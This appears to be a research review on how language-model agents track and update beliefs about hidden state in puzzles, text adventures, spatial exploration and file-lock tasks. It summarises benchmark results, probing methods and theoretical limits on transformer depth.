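On the hardest level of Nut and Bolt, GPT-6 Astra changed the stacks 65 times, never broke up a finished stack and never restarted. The human made 431 changes and restarted 17 times. The human did better on Bolt Unscrew. On their first attempt at the fourth Hard level, both reached a dead end by filling all the free holes without removing a board. The human changed the opening on the second attempt and cleared the level on the third. GPT-6 Astra, with code available, reached the same kind of dead end in its first five attempts and cleared the level on the eighth. Without code, it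 reached this level with two minutes left and didn't finish it.

The Nut and Bolt result doesn't fit the second half of the argument well. A legal move can ruin that game too, by using up empty space that later moves need. GPT-6 Astra won more efficiently than the human, so it must have preserved enough options. This suggests that it can judge future options well in at least some puzzles, and that its difficulty is with something specific to Bolt Unscrew, such as working out from a picture which screws hold which boards.

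The human's success in Bolt Unscrew also depended a lot on trial and error. Over both difficulties, 52 of the human's 69 attempts ended in a dead end. Completing the eight Hard levels took 52 restarts and 2,500 clicks within an hour. At the agents' typical speed, an agent would make roughly 1,000 inputs in that time, so it couldn't fail and restart as many times. Changing an opening after it fails once is an advantage, but it is a different skill from foreseeing the dead end. The comparison also includes only one person, who played each objective once.

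These games are also a weak test of memory for hidden state, because each new screenshot shows the current board. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play shows that it can read a board and plan many moves, but not how long it could keep track of a stack it couldn't see.

Stopping an agent before a move and asking it which holes are free, what the board will look like after the move, and whether the level can still be solved afterwards would separate errors in tracking the board from errors in planning more clearly. An agent that got only the last question wrong would understand the board but misjudge whether the level could still be solved. LongPuzzleBench's records contain agents' stated reasons but no systematic answers to questions like these.

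### Text adventures and long histories

In a text adventure, the player types commands such as "go north" or "take lamp", and the game replies with a description of the current room. Other rooms and most objects are out of sight, so the player must remember them. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s, some of which can take people more than 30 hours. The agent has no tools or notepad, but the full history stays in its context throughout each run of up to 500 commands.

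GPT-5 made the most progress, reaching an average of 37.8% of each game's checkpoints. With the official hint booklets in its context, it reached 71.2%. No model finished a game without the hints, and GPT-5 finished five with them. These scores are from August 2025, so they don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The Center for AI Safety, which published the benchmark, later included text adventures in a combined index of text abilities. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the index, but the newsletter gave no separate score for the games.

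As the histories grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, agents began to make mistakes about what they had done. Some counted objects as picked up when they hadn't taken them. In *Zork I*, models gave the Studio as the place where they had dropped a matchbook, but they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then had trouble getting back down, although they only needed to reverse their route. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), an article about the benchmark, adds that all the leading models struggled in the *Zork I* maze.

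In both the matchbook and cliff examples, the harness had kept the answer in the context. The matchbook example resembles a question from the boxes task, except that the agent's own commands moved the object and thousands of words about other events surrounded those commands. The cliff example also requires the agent to reverse both the order of the moves and each direction. If the way up was north and then east, the way down is west and then south.

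Phan and colleagues chose these examples by reading transcripts and don't report how often such errors happened. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from long histories. An agent that stops making progress after 300 commands may have lost track of the game, or it may have reached a puzzle it couldn't have solved even with a perfect memory. The hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress even though they made its context longer, so not knowing what to do was clearly a large part of the problem.

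Infocom's games also have dead ends, but TextQuests lets the agent escape them by saving the game after every command and allowing a return to any earlier point. With this feature, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 made over ten percentage points more progress after 500 steps. The agent still has to work out when to go back and how far. The progress score doesn't measure this directly, because it counts the best point the agent reached, even if the agent later makes the game unwinnable.

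### The rotating room

The blogger Derek James built a text adventure that tests whether an agent can understand an effect it doesn't see. James wrote a new game to avoid puzzles that models might have seen in training. The game has ten rooms, and the player must collect three keys to escape.

The hardest puzzle involves a round room with two openings. Turning a crank two rooms away rotates the room, and the player can enter it only when an opening lines up with a neighbouring room's doorway. A diagram on the wall beside the crank shows which of the round room's four sides are open. When the diagram's south side is green, the round room is open to the foyer, which is south of it. A player in the foyer must therefore go north to use an opening that the diagram marks as south.

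Turning the crank changes the game's state, but the agent observes only a grinding noise and a changed diagram. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (James, June 2026) reported that models up to Claude Opus 4.8 did badly at connecting the crank's room with the round room. Some took the diagram to be the puzzle. Others thought the crank changed the exits of the room it was in. Agents that did connect the crank to the round room usually looked for a south exit in the room where they were standing. Occasionally an agent got through by luck.

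These agents had counted the crank's turns correctly but misunderstood what a turn did, so careful tracking would not have corrected their mistake. The harness supplied a map, a list of hypotheses and a diagram of causes and effects, which the agent could update at every step, but the accuracy of these records depended on what the agent wrote in them.

An agent can also reach a correct conclusion and fail to write it down. *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* (James, July) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a doorway in the foyer unexpectedly open and correctly worked out that the crank controlled the round room. It didn't add the link between the crank and the room to its diagram of causes, although it would need to turn the crank again later. Claude Fable 5 added the correct link at about the same point in its run.

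In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish the game, taking 76 turns where a perfect player would take 48. James explains in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* that the model worked out the rotating room by testing two wrong ideas. It first thought that the crank turned the foyer, but found nothing changed when it went to look. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock in another room, so it turned the crank again and went to check. The lock was unchanged. On its way back through the foyer, the model saw that the north passage was now open and corrected its account of what the crank did.

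The agent found the passage partly by luck, because it had gone to check a lock unrelated to the crank. However, it had also written in its notes that the trip would let it look at the foyer's north doorway again. It used what it saw there to replace a belief, which the agents in June had rarely managed to do.

This was a single successful run, and James had adjusted the harness the night before, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone. Claude Fable 5 had already worked out the rotating room in two of three trials without finishing the game. Claude Opus 5 had the most trouble with a different puzzle, in which it had to focus a lantern's light with a magnifying glass. It tried three wrong ideas, put the lantern down and almost left without it.

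## Asking agents what they believe during exploration

A bad move can come from a wrong belief about the puzzle or from a poor choice based on a correct belief. To find out which, researchers can stop the agent between moves, ask it to describe the state, and compare its answer with the true state, which the program running the environment always has. For example, an agent looking for a key might draw a map when asked and then walk towards the wrong room. If the map shows the key where it really is, the agent made a poor choice. If the map shows the key in the room the agent is walking towards, the choice was sensible but the belief was wrong.

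*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) measures the quality of a belief by the probability it assigns to the true state, so an agent that assigns 0.6 to the ball's real place in the cup game would score 0.6. In most experiments, researchers ask language models for something simpler, such as a map, a yes-or-no answer or a written note.

### Exploring rooms in text and in pictures

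*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models as agents in three connected rooms containing 12 objects. The agent knows the objects' names but not where they are or which way they face. It has up to 20 steps, in which it can go to an object in view, turn, or look at what is within the 90 degrees in front of it. Looking returns a description such as "chair is front-left and near" in the text version, and an image of the same rooms in the picture version.

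The agent decided when to stop exploring, then answered questions such as what it would see from another object's position. In a second condition, the models read a history of observations that a scripted program had collected, then answered. In a third, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro received the true map.

| Average score | Own exploration | Supplied history | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0% | 90.4% | about 95% |
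| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5% | 86.5% | about 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, text | 65.9% | 73.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2, pictures | 46.0% | 57.1% | about 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, pictures | 57.3% | 60.5% | about 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, pictures | 29.6% | 43.1% | – |

Every model did worse when it explored for itself, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues call active exploration the bottleneck. This fits GPT-5.2's text results. It scored 18 points lower with its own exploration than with the supplied history, but only about 5 points lower with the supplied history than with the true map. With pictures, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro lost most of their points because they struggled to turn the pictures into a correct map. Even with a history that covered every object, GPT-5.2 scored about 38 points lower than with the true map, and Gemini 3 Pro about 35 points lower.

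The program that collected the text histories chose its viewpoints to remove every ambiguity, which explains part of the gap in text. But GPT-5.2 scored higher even with histories from a simpler program that looked in all four directions in each room. It scored 83.9% with those histories, which took about nine steps to collect, and 72.0% with its own exploration, which took 11.4 steps on average. GPT-5.2 often headed for a new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the current room partly unexplored. It was also worse than Gemini 3 Pro at identifying which marked points it hadn't seen yet, so it may have stopped early because it underestimated how much was left to see.

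Three people who explored five scenes in each version averaged 86.7% in text and 96.4% with pictures. Every model, by contrast, scored lower with pictures than in text, though three people are too few for a precise comparison.

The agent explores rooms rather than solving a puzzle. Its actions change where it is and what it sees, but never move or turn an object. The task is therefore similar to CubeBench with partial views, before the agent first turns the cube, except that here the researchers also ask the agent what it believes.

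### Scoring a map at every step

After each step, the agent writes out a map with the position and facing direction of every object it has seen. It also makes a separate map of the objects currently in view, which shows whether it read the latest observation correctly.

Correctness compares the final map with the true one. It is the average of three scores: the positions of the objects, the directions between pairs of objects, and the way each object faces. The position score is

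(K ÷ N) × e^(−RMSE ÷ L)

K is the number of objects on the agent's map, N is the true number, RMSE is the typical error in position, and L is the objects' typical distance from the map's origin. A map that includes 9 of the 12 objects, with a typical error of one-tenth of L, scores 0.75 × 0.90, or about 68%.

Stability measures whether the agent keeps what it has learned. After each step, every object the agent saw earlier scores 1 if its entry is at least as accurate as it was one step before, and 0 otherwise.

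| | Position when first seen | Position on final map | Position stability | Facing when first seen | Facing on final map | Facing stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 87% | 75% | 68% | 100% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 88% | 76% | 68% | 100% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2, pictures | 72% | 42% | 56% | 34% | 20% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, pictures | 69% | 63% | 62% | 44% | 32% | 62% |

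Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that agents overwrite correct beliefs with wrong ones, so their maps get worse over time. The stability scores are weaker evidence of this than they appear. If a model redrew its map at every step with new random errors of the same average size, each entry would get worse about half the time and better the other half. The stability score would be around 50%, even though the map as a whole never got worse. An entry that stays wrong in the same way also counts as stable.

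The drop from first sight to the final map is more direct evidence of decay. It is large for GPT-5.2 with pictures (72% to 42%) but small for Gemini 3 Pro (69% to 63%). GPT-5.2's drop may not all be forgetting, because the final score also penalises objects missing from the map, and GPT-5.2 tended to leave rooms partly unexplored. Following the same objects from first sight to the end would measure decay more cleanly.

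### Moving or turning four objects

Another experiment tests whether agents give up beliefs that are no longer true. After the agent finishes exploring, the experimenters secretly move or turn four objects. The agent keeps its history, explores again and reports which objects have changed. The F1 score for detecting changes penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

| | Moved objects detected | Turned objects detected | Position inertia | Orientation inertia |
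|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 98.4% | 97.9% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 98.8% | 98.7% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, pictures | 68.0% | 14.3% | 34.7% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, pictures | 82.5% | 23.9% | 14.4% | 51.1% |

Belief inertia means keeping an outdated belief after observing evidence that the state has changed. For a turned object, the measure is simple: the agent shows inertia if it reports the same facing direction as before. For a moved object, the score is

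cos θ × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle, measured at the object's true new place, between the directions to the agent's new belief and its old belief. The distance between the two beliefs is d, and σ is the agent's typical error on objects that didn't move. Suppose the agent believes that a lamp is 2 metres along a wall, and the experimenters move it to 6 metres. If the agent still puts it at 2 metres, the score is 1. If it says 3 metres and σ is 1 metre, the score is 0.61, because the answer has moved only slightly from the old place. If it says 7 metres, the score is close to zero, because the remaining error is unrelated to the old place.

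In text, both models noticed nearly every change and showed little inertia. With pictures, GPT-5.2 gave the old facing direction for 68.9% of the turned objects. In its summary of the research, Stanford AI Lab takes this to mean that agents often fail to overwrite their memory despite seeing the change.

Poor perception could produce the same number. When GPT-5.2 first saw an object in a picture, it got the facing direction right only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A model that can't detect which way a chair faces may give the same default answer before and after someone turns it, and so score high on inertia without having received usable evidence of the change. The measure also counts an unchanged answer as inertia when the turn has made it correct, which can easily happen when most of the old beliefs were wrong.

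Position inertia is better evidence, because GPT-5.2 could read positions from pictures fairly well. Its score of 34.7% suggests that old locations influenced its new answers. For orientation, a fairer test would show the model only the new picture and ask which way the object faces, then measure inertia only for objects whose orientation it can read.

### Before an action, after it, and after its result

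*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of perception by using a household simulation described entirely in text. The agents sometimes ignored what they had just read. For example, an agent looking for a knife saw one on the table in front of it, then wrote that it still needed to find a knife and searched elsewhere.

To measure the agent's belief, they add a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and read the scores (logits) that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the facts, so they subtract the difference the model shows with no history at all:

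β = [yes(history) − no(history)] − [yes(no history) − no(no history)]

If the true answer is "no", they reverse the sign, so a positive value always means a correct belief. A value farther from zero indicates more confidence.

In 100 cases where an agent ignored an observation, the agent's belief was measured at three points. Before the action that led to the observation, the average belief was close to zero, so the agent had no strong view. After the action but before its result, the belief was strong and wrong. After the agent read the result, the belief improved slightly but was still wrong.

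The last measurement is less informative than it seems, because the researchers had picked cases in which the agent's next thought failed to use the observation. In a separate check, the measured belief matched the agent's next thought more than 90% of the time, so a wrong belief at the third point was almost guaranteed. It is more interesting that the error appeared before the result arrived. The agents seem to have assumed what their action would achieve or reveal and reasoned from that assumption instead of the observation. In a puzzle, an agent might similarly assume that a move has worked and overlook a board that shows it hasn't.

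A long history did not cause the problem. When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed inertia.

They then added a description of the true state to the end of the history. The measured beliefs became correct and the agents completed more of the tasks, so in many cases the agents could act well once they had the right belief. However, the description may have contained more information than the observation the agents had ignored. Repeating that observation instead would test more directly whether the agents acted badly because they had failed to use it.

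Their proposed remedy has the agent write down what it expected to happen, compare this with what it observed, and then write an updated account of the state, which replaces most of the history. The method raised the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2, which had not been trained to use it, from 47.6% to 49.8% on unfamiliar household tasks, a gain of only three tasks out of 134. Gains were larger when the researchers trained small models to use the method. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning went from 70.8% to 79.1% on the same tasks.

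The method also beat a prompt that made DeepSeek V3.2 reflect several times. That prompt scored 46.3% with slightly more reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, though the margin is about five tasks. In the published prompts, the agent states its expectation when the observation is already in its context, so it may not report what it really expected. Asking for the prediction before revealing the result would fix this.

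### Seeing enough and putting it together

An agent's belief can also be wrong because it never looked in the right place. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a failure to combine what the agent saw. The agent sees a hidden image of one or two handwritten digits through a small square window, which it moves up, down, left or right until it is ready to name the digits. Most models could read the digits easily when shown the whole image.

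In one condition, the agent's context kept every glimpse as a separate image. In another, the agent saw only the current glimpse and relied on its own written notes for earlier ones. Afterwards, the researchers pasted each agent's glimpses into their correct places on a single canvas, adding nothing the agent hadn't already seen, and asked the same model to answer again.

| Both digits correct | Whole image | Separate glimpses | Same glimpses on a canvas | Written notes | Glimpses from that run on a canvas |
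|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 15% | 42% | 18% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 13% | 36% | 13% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 22% | 41% | 6% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 6% |

The canvas helped most in the runs with written notes, where Claude Fable 5 went from 18% to 69%. This increase came both from combining the glimpses and from restoring pictures that the agent could no longer see. The runs with separate glimpses are a cleaner test of how well the agent combines glimpses, because all the pictures were already in its context. Claude Fable 5 still gained 27 points there, so without the canvas it had misidentified many digits even though it had seen enough to identify them.

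Toh and colleagues argue that looking at the digits is not the main barrier, partly because agents that saw more than 75% of both digits still named both correctly only 26% of the time. But the canvas scores show that coverage also mattered a lot. With separate glimpses, Claude Fable 5 still scored 47 points lower than it did with the whole image, even when the researchers assembled the canvas for it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the canvas in that condition because it usually stopped far too early, taking about 17 of its 78 available steps and seeing only 35% of the digits' strokes.

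An agent can produce a good canvas and still answer incorrectly. GPT-5.6 Sol explored more at a higher reasoning setting, and it read 59% of the resulting two-digit canvases correctly. Gemini 3.7 Flash read 74% of the same canvases correctly, so the difference came from how the models interpreted them.

In 17 of 39 episodes that the researchers examined, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote the wrong identity for a digit in its notes. In 15 of those 17, it kept that identity in its final answer even after seeing more of the digit. This looks like belief inertia, but the 39 episodes appear to have been failures, so they would rarely include mistakes that the model corrected.

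The form of the notes also mattered. When Gemini 3.7 Flash took free-form notes on two-digit images, 45% of its moves returned to a place it had already seen. When it also had to record coordinates, that share fell to 14%, and its accuracy rose from 6% to 28%. With either kind of notes, it missed one of the digits completely in about a quarter of episodes.

When the harness let Gemini 3.7 Flash run code, the model wrote programs to paste the glimpses together without being told to. Its accuracy on two digits was 63%, compared with 47% in an ordinary conversation. It also looked at more of the image, so the improvement didn't come from the pasting alone. GPT-5.6 Terra had the same tools but did no better with one digit than without them.

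The digits never change, so MNIST-PRO tests whether an agent can build up beliefs about a hidden state, but not whether it can update them after an action changes that state.

### Spending steps to check a belief

An agent that suspects its belief is out of date can often check it, but checking uses a move. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, study which beliefs are worth using a move to check. Their agents keep a table of facts about one of three small simulated worlds, such as where objects are, which tools are available or which routes are open. These facts can change during a run. At each step, the agent either acts or checks one fact, which corrects that entry in its table.

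The EnvProbe method adds up four scores for each fact: how important the fact is to the task, how closely the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how uncertain the agent says it is about the fact. The agent checks the fact with the highest total if that total is above a threshold and the agent has checks left.

In the tool world, 43.1% of the agent's final beliefs were correct with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals.

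| Scores used to choose a check | Final beliefs correct |
|---|---|
| All four | 43.1% |
| All except importance | 27.1% |
| All except dependence of the next action | 31.0% |
| All except time since the last check | 40.5% |
| All except stated uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Only importance and dependence | 49.1% |

The agent's stated uncertainty made its choice of checks worse, probably because an agent can be confident in a wrong belief. If it is confident about six of its ten wrong beliefs, a rule that checks only uncertain beliefs can find at most the other four. The agents stuck in Bolt Unscrew had the same problem, as they were usually sure that they had missed a click.

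However, more accurate beliefs did not always lead to more success. The agent completed 20.5% of tasks when it used all four scores and 8.2% without the uncertainty score. Each check uses a step, so an agent with 20 steps can make only five checks on a task that needs 15 actions.

These results are weak evidence that EnvProbe's checks repair beliefs in the way Song and Cai describe. In the world of tools, where EnvProbe did best, their records contain no check that corrected a wrong belief. They attribute this to a limitation of the scoring, but the source of the improvement remains unclear. In the other two worlds, EnvProbe's beliefs were 34.1% correct, compared with 38.7% in the one score they report for agents that never checked. The two figures may come from different sets of runs. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

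Checking a belief also takes more actions in some puzzles than in others. An agent that sees the whole board after every move can check its beliefs without extra actions, and it is more likely to fail by ignoring what it sees, as in the search for the knife. An agent with a partial view may have to turn the puzzle round or walk back to another room to check.

### What an answer can show

Asking an agent what it believes may change the belief. Toh and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They tested Gemini models with and without written notes, keeping every glimpse in the context. Having to write notes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on single digits from 38% to 57%, but Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65% without notes and 64% with them. Asking questions at every step could therefore make one model look much better at tracking than it would be without them, and have no effect on another.

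When Zhang, Huang and colleagues had models write out a map immediately before answering questions about the rooms, scores fell slightly. They conclude that the models' internal beliefs are richer than the maps the models write. The models may also have made mistakes while writing the map and then relied on it. Either way, an error on the map doesn't prove that the model would have made the same error without writing one.

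Even when researchers question a copy of the run, the question may prompt the copy to work out something the original never did. For example, "Is the knife on the table?" points the copy to the fact that the original overlooked. The boxes task suggested that a model may gather the relevant facts only when a question names them. A correct answer then shows that the agent could have known the state, but not that it was using that knowledge when it chose its move. Asking for a complete map gives less of a hint, but a map is harder to write.

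Agents may also not act on the beliefs they report. In the rooms, more accurate maps went with better answers to the later questions, but the correlations were moderate (0.42 to 0.47 in text and 0.57 to 0.65 with pictures). Differences in map quality therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in text scores and up to two-fifths with pictures. In MNIST-PRO, agents sometimes wrote that they were exploring a new region while moving back to an old one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly reported a wall in its way and walked into it.

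One way to avoid this is to make the stated belief the agent's only information about the past. The remedy in *Seeing Isn't Believing* partly does this by replacing most of the history with a written account. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) goes further by storing the belief outside the model as a probability for each possible state, and giving it to the model that chooses the action. Researchers can then inspect the same belief that the agent receives. But, as with MAKER, software does much of the tracking for the model.

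## Activations, written reasoning and the action taken

An agent can describe the state correctly and then act as if the state were different. For example, one agent reported a wall and then walked into it. Researchers study the activations a model computes as it reads and the reasoning it writes before it acts to find out what its actions depend on. This work also bears on whether a model keeps a running account of the state or works it out again each time it needs it.

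### How many updates fit in one pass

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent updates it can make before it writes anything. In each layer, a position in the text can use what earlier positions computed in the layer below, so a model with 32 layers can chain at most 32 of these steps before it produces its next word, however long the input is. That word is then added to the input, and the next pass can build on it.

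According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Some puzzles with a finite set of states are as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, as is widely conjectured, no transformer can follow such a puzzle in one pass for inputs of every length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰.

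Writing intermediate steps extends what a transformer can do, and the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. Logarithmic growth adds little. Linear growth lets the model follow any puzzle with a finite set of states, because it can write down the new state after each update. Polynomial growth lets it solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

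The positive results hold for an idealised transformer. Its attention must be split equally among the best matches in the earlier text and must exclude the current position. The model must also be able to normalise selected parts of its activations (projected pre-norm), and the precision of its numbers must grow slowly as the input gets longer. The negative result doesn't need these changes to the architecture, but it does depend on limited precision and on the unproved conjecture. None of these results shows what a model will learn in training.

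The limit also doesn't apply to every puzzle. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give the example of a light switch, where a fixed-depth circuit can work out whether the light is on by checking whether the number of flips is odd or even. But unless the conjecture is false, such a circuit can't follow every sequence of swaps among five objects, or every sequence of chess moves written as a starting square and a target square. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) adds that tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem of this type. The cup game is therefore hard in this sense with five cups, but not with three or four.

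Even for the hard puzzles, the limit applies to inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. This is possible because a model can merge updates in pairs. For example, "swap 2 and 5, then swap 4 and 5" has the same effect as one rearrangement that sends 2 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 2. The model can work this out without knowing where the ball is, so it can merge many pairs at the same time, reducing eight swaps to four rearrangements, then two, then one. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 107 updates and 80 layers for about 440,000, so every four extra layers double the length the model can handle.

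Training may not find such an efficient method. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, with the correct running result at every step as a guide. Two-layer models stayed correct for about 8 steps, four-layer models for about 30 and eight-layer models for about 110. Other models that learned to write out the running result at each step were correct at every length up to 128 steps. Replacing the written results with filler reduced their accuracy to one in 60, the same as guessing.

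He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a text puzzle about an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt listed what each rotation does from every orientation. With full reasoning, Qwen3-32B named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without reasoning, no model scored above 3%. It is more likely that the models had never learned to make this kind of update without writing than that they hit the depth limit. The limit can't explain a failure after only four rotations, and the models did equally badly on versions of the task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve at any length.

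Much stronger models also fail on long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on long lists of changes to variables. The models did well when each change set or overwrote a value. When the changes added to a value or swapped two values, accuracy fell to chance for inputs of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Only the swaps are theoretically beyond a fixed-depth model, so the depth limit doesn't explain the failures with addition. These are reasoning models, and small errors compounding over thousands of steps could explain both kinds of failure.

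### Puzzle boards in a model's activations

The best-known evidence that a transformer can represent a board it is never shown comes from Othello, a game in which each move flips some of the opponent's pieces. In 2023, researchers trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves and found that a probe could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. Later studies showed that a linear probe, the simplest kind, was enough, and extended the result to chess. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) summarise this history in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*.

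Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to solve two sizes of Rubik's cube. Each model receives a scrambled cube and writes a list of moves without seeing the cube again, so it has to work out the intermediate states itself. Some models learned only to predict the moves of a solution. Others also learned to predict the colour of every sticker after each move (state supervision), either in an earlier stage of training or at the same time.

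Probes read the stickers more accurately from the models with state supervision. To check whether the models used this information, the experimenters replaced the cube's state in the activations with a different one. The models with state supervision were more likely to switch to a move that suited the new state. They also solved more cubes, counting only solutions at most three moves longer than the shortest one.

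| Full-size cubes solved | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on moves only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Trained on states, then on moves | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Trained on both at once | 25.7% | 29.6% |

Models with better internal states gained more from reinforcement learning, about four points compared with two. The paper emphasises this difference, but most of these models' final lead was already there before reinforcement learning. Training on both tasks at once used the same solutions as training on moves only, so extra data can't explain the jointly trained models' lead.

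Across 41 models that differed only in how much they had practised state prediction, probe accuracy and success on full-size cubes had a correlation of 0.98 after reinforcement learning. More practice could have improved both, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment in which the state was overwritten. When a fixed amount of data was split between state prediction and practice at solving, the models usually did best with about an eighth of it used for state prediction.

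These models were trained only on the cube. They show that a transformer can hold a puzzle's state in its activations and solve more puzzles as a result, but a model trained on ordinary text may have learned a different method.

### Gathering facts when the question comes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* investigates how language models do the boxes task, mainly with CodeLlama-13B. One set of probes predicted which box held each object. Another predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. Just before the model answered, the probes for the named box were right nearly 90% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 50%. The probes for all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%.

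This is evidence against a running account of every box, but a model could also store each box's contents at a different place in the text. The researchers looked for updated contents at the words describing each operation and didn't find them there either. They also tested whether the model applies the operations one after another from layer to layer, which should make a box's earlier contents easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents easiest to read in later ones. They found no such order with their probes. The model seems to gather the relevant facts from the whole text at once when it reaches the question.

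To see how the model tracks PUT operations, the researchers copied activations between runs on different texts and recorded which attention heads affected the answer. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. When the text says "Put the watch into Box 1", some heads link the watch's position in the text to the box number. When the question names Box 1, other heads retrieve the position from that earlier box number. A last group uses the position to find the word "watch" and makes the model more likely to output it. The model finds the objects in the opening description in much the same way.

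REMOVE operations work differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the activations at the word "jar" contain a tag that later makes the model less likely to name the jar than other objects. The tag applies to the jar in any box, so removing an object from an unrelated box also lowered its rank among the possible answers. When the researchers erased the tag at the word "jar", the model could name the jar again. Erasing the same information at the box number did not have this effect, even though a probe could read the information more accurately there.

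Models handle removal unreliably because the tag doesn't depend on the box. After the text removed a hat from one box, they also left out a hat that was in another. Erasing the tag repaired 66% of these errors in CodeLlama-13B, but only 24% of the errors in which an object left one box and later went into another. In those cases, the model also has to work out which operation came last, and the tag doesn't help with that.

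Small models trained on rearrangements, by contrast, do combine updates from layer to layer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests that the boxes task discourages this because its operations name the objects they affect, so a model can look up the mentions instead. Many puzzles don't allow this shortcut. A swap in the cup game names two places but not the ball, and a turn of a Rubik's cube names none of the stickers it moves.

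### Files whose locks change

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests how an agent's actions depend on its reasoning when the state keeps changing. The agent manages three log files and a report. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

The agent starts with a list of which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file was toggled, but not whether it is now locked. If beta.log starts unlocked and the job toggles it twice, it is unlocked again. The agent can check a lock, but each check uses one of its eight turns.

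Every observation and command stays in the context, so the agent always has enough information to work out the state of each lock. This is as simple as tracking the light switch, so the depth limit doesn't stop a model from doing it in one pass.

The agents were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models from the same developer. Both can reason before answering or answer directly. The experimenters also varied how much of the agent's earlier replies stayed in the context. The violation rate is the share of attempted file moves and deletions that targeted a locked file.

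| Violation rate | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning, only commands kept | 1.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, commands and short replies kept | 2.3% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

Reasoning before each command made by far the biggest difference. It also raised the share of episodes that Qwen3-8B completed without breaking a rule from 44% to about 75%, so the agent wasn't just avoiding risky moves. Reasoning helped at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but it lowered the violation rate less at 14 billion (11.5 points) than at 8 billion (20.5 points, in a version that kept the short replies). The benefit could be even smaller in leading models, which are much larger.

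Keeping earlier reasoning in the context lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only 0.5 points over eight turns, too little to distinguish from no effect. Over 16 turns, with seven toggles, it lowered the rate by 2.8 points. That reduction is small compared with the effect of reasoning at each step, but it removed more than half of the remaining violations. Retained reasoning also raised Qwen3.5-9B's success over eight turns from 53% to 65%. The title *Computation, Not Memory* therefore understates the value of memory, especially for long puzzles. An agent might need its earlier reasoning even more if the harness trimmed the history, which it never did here.

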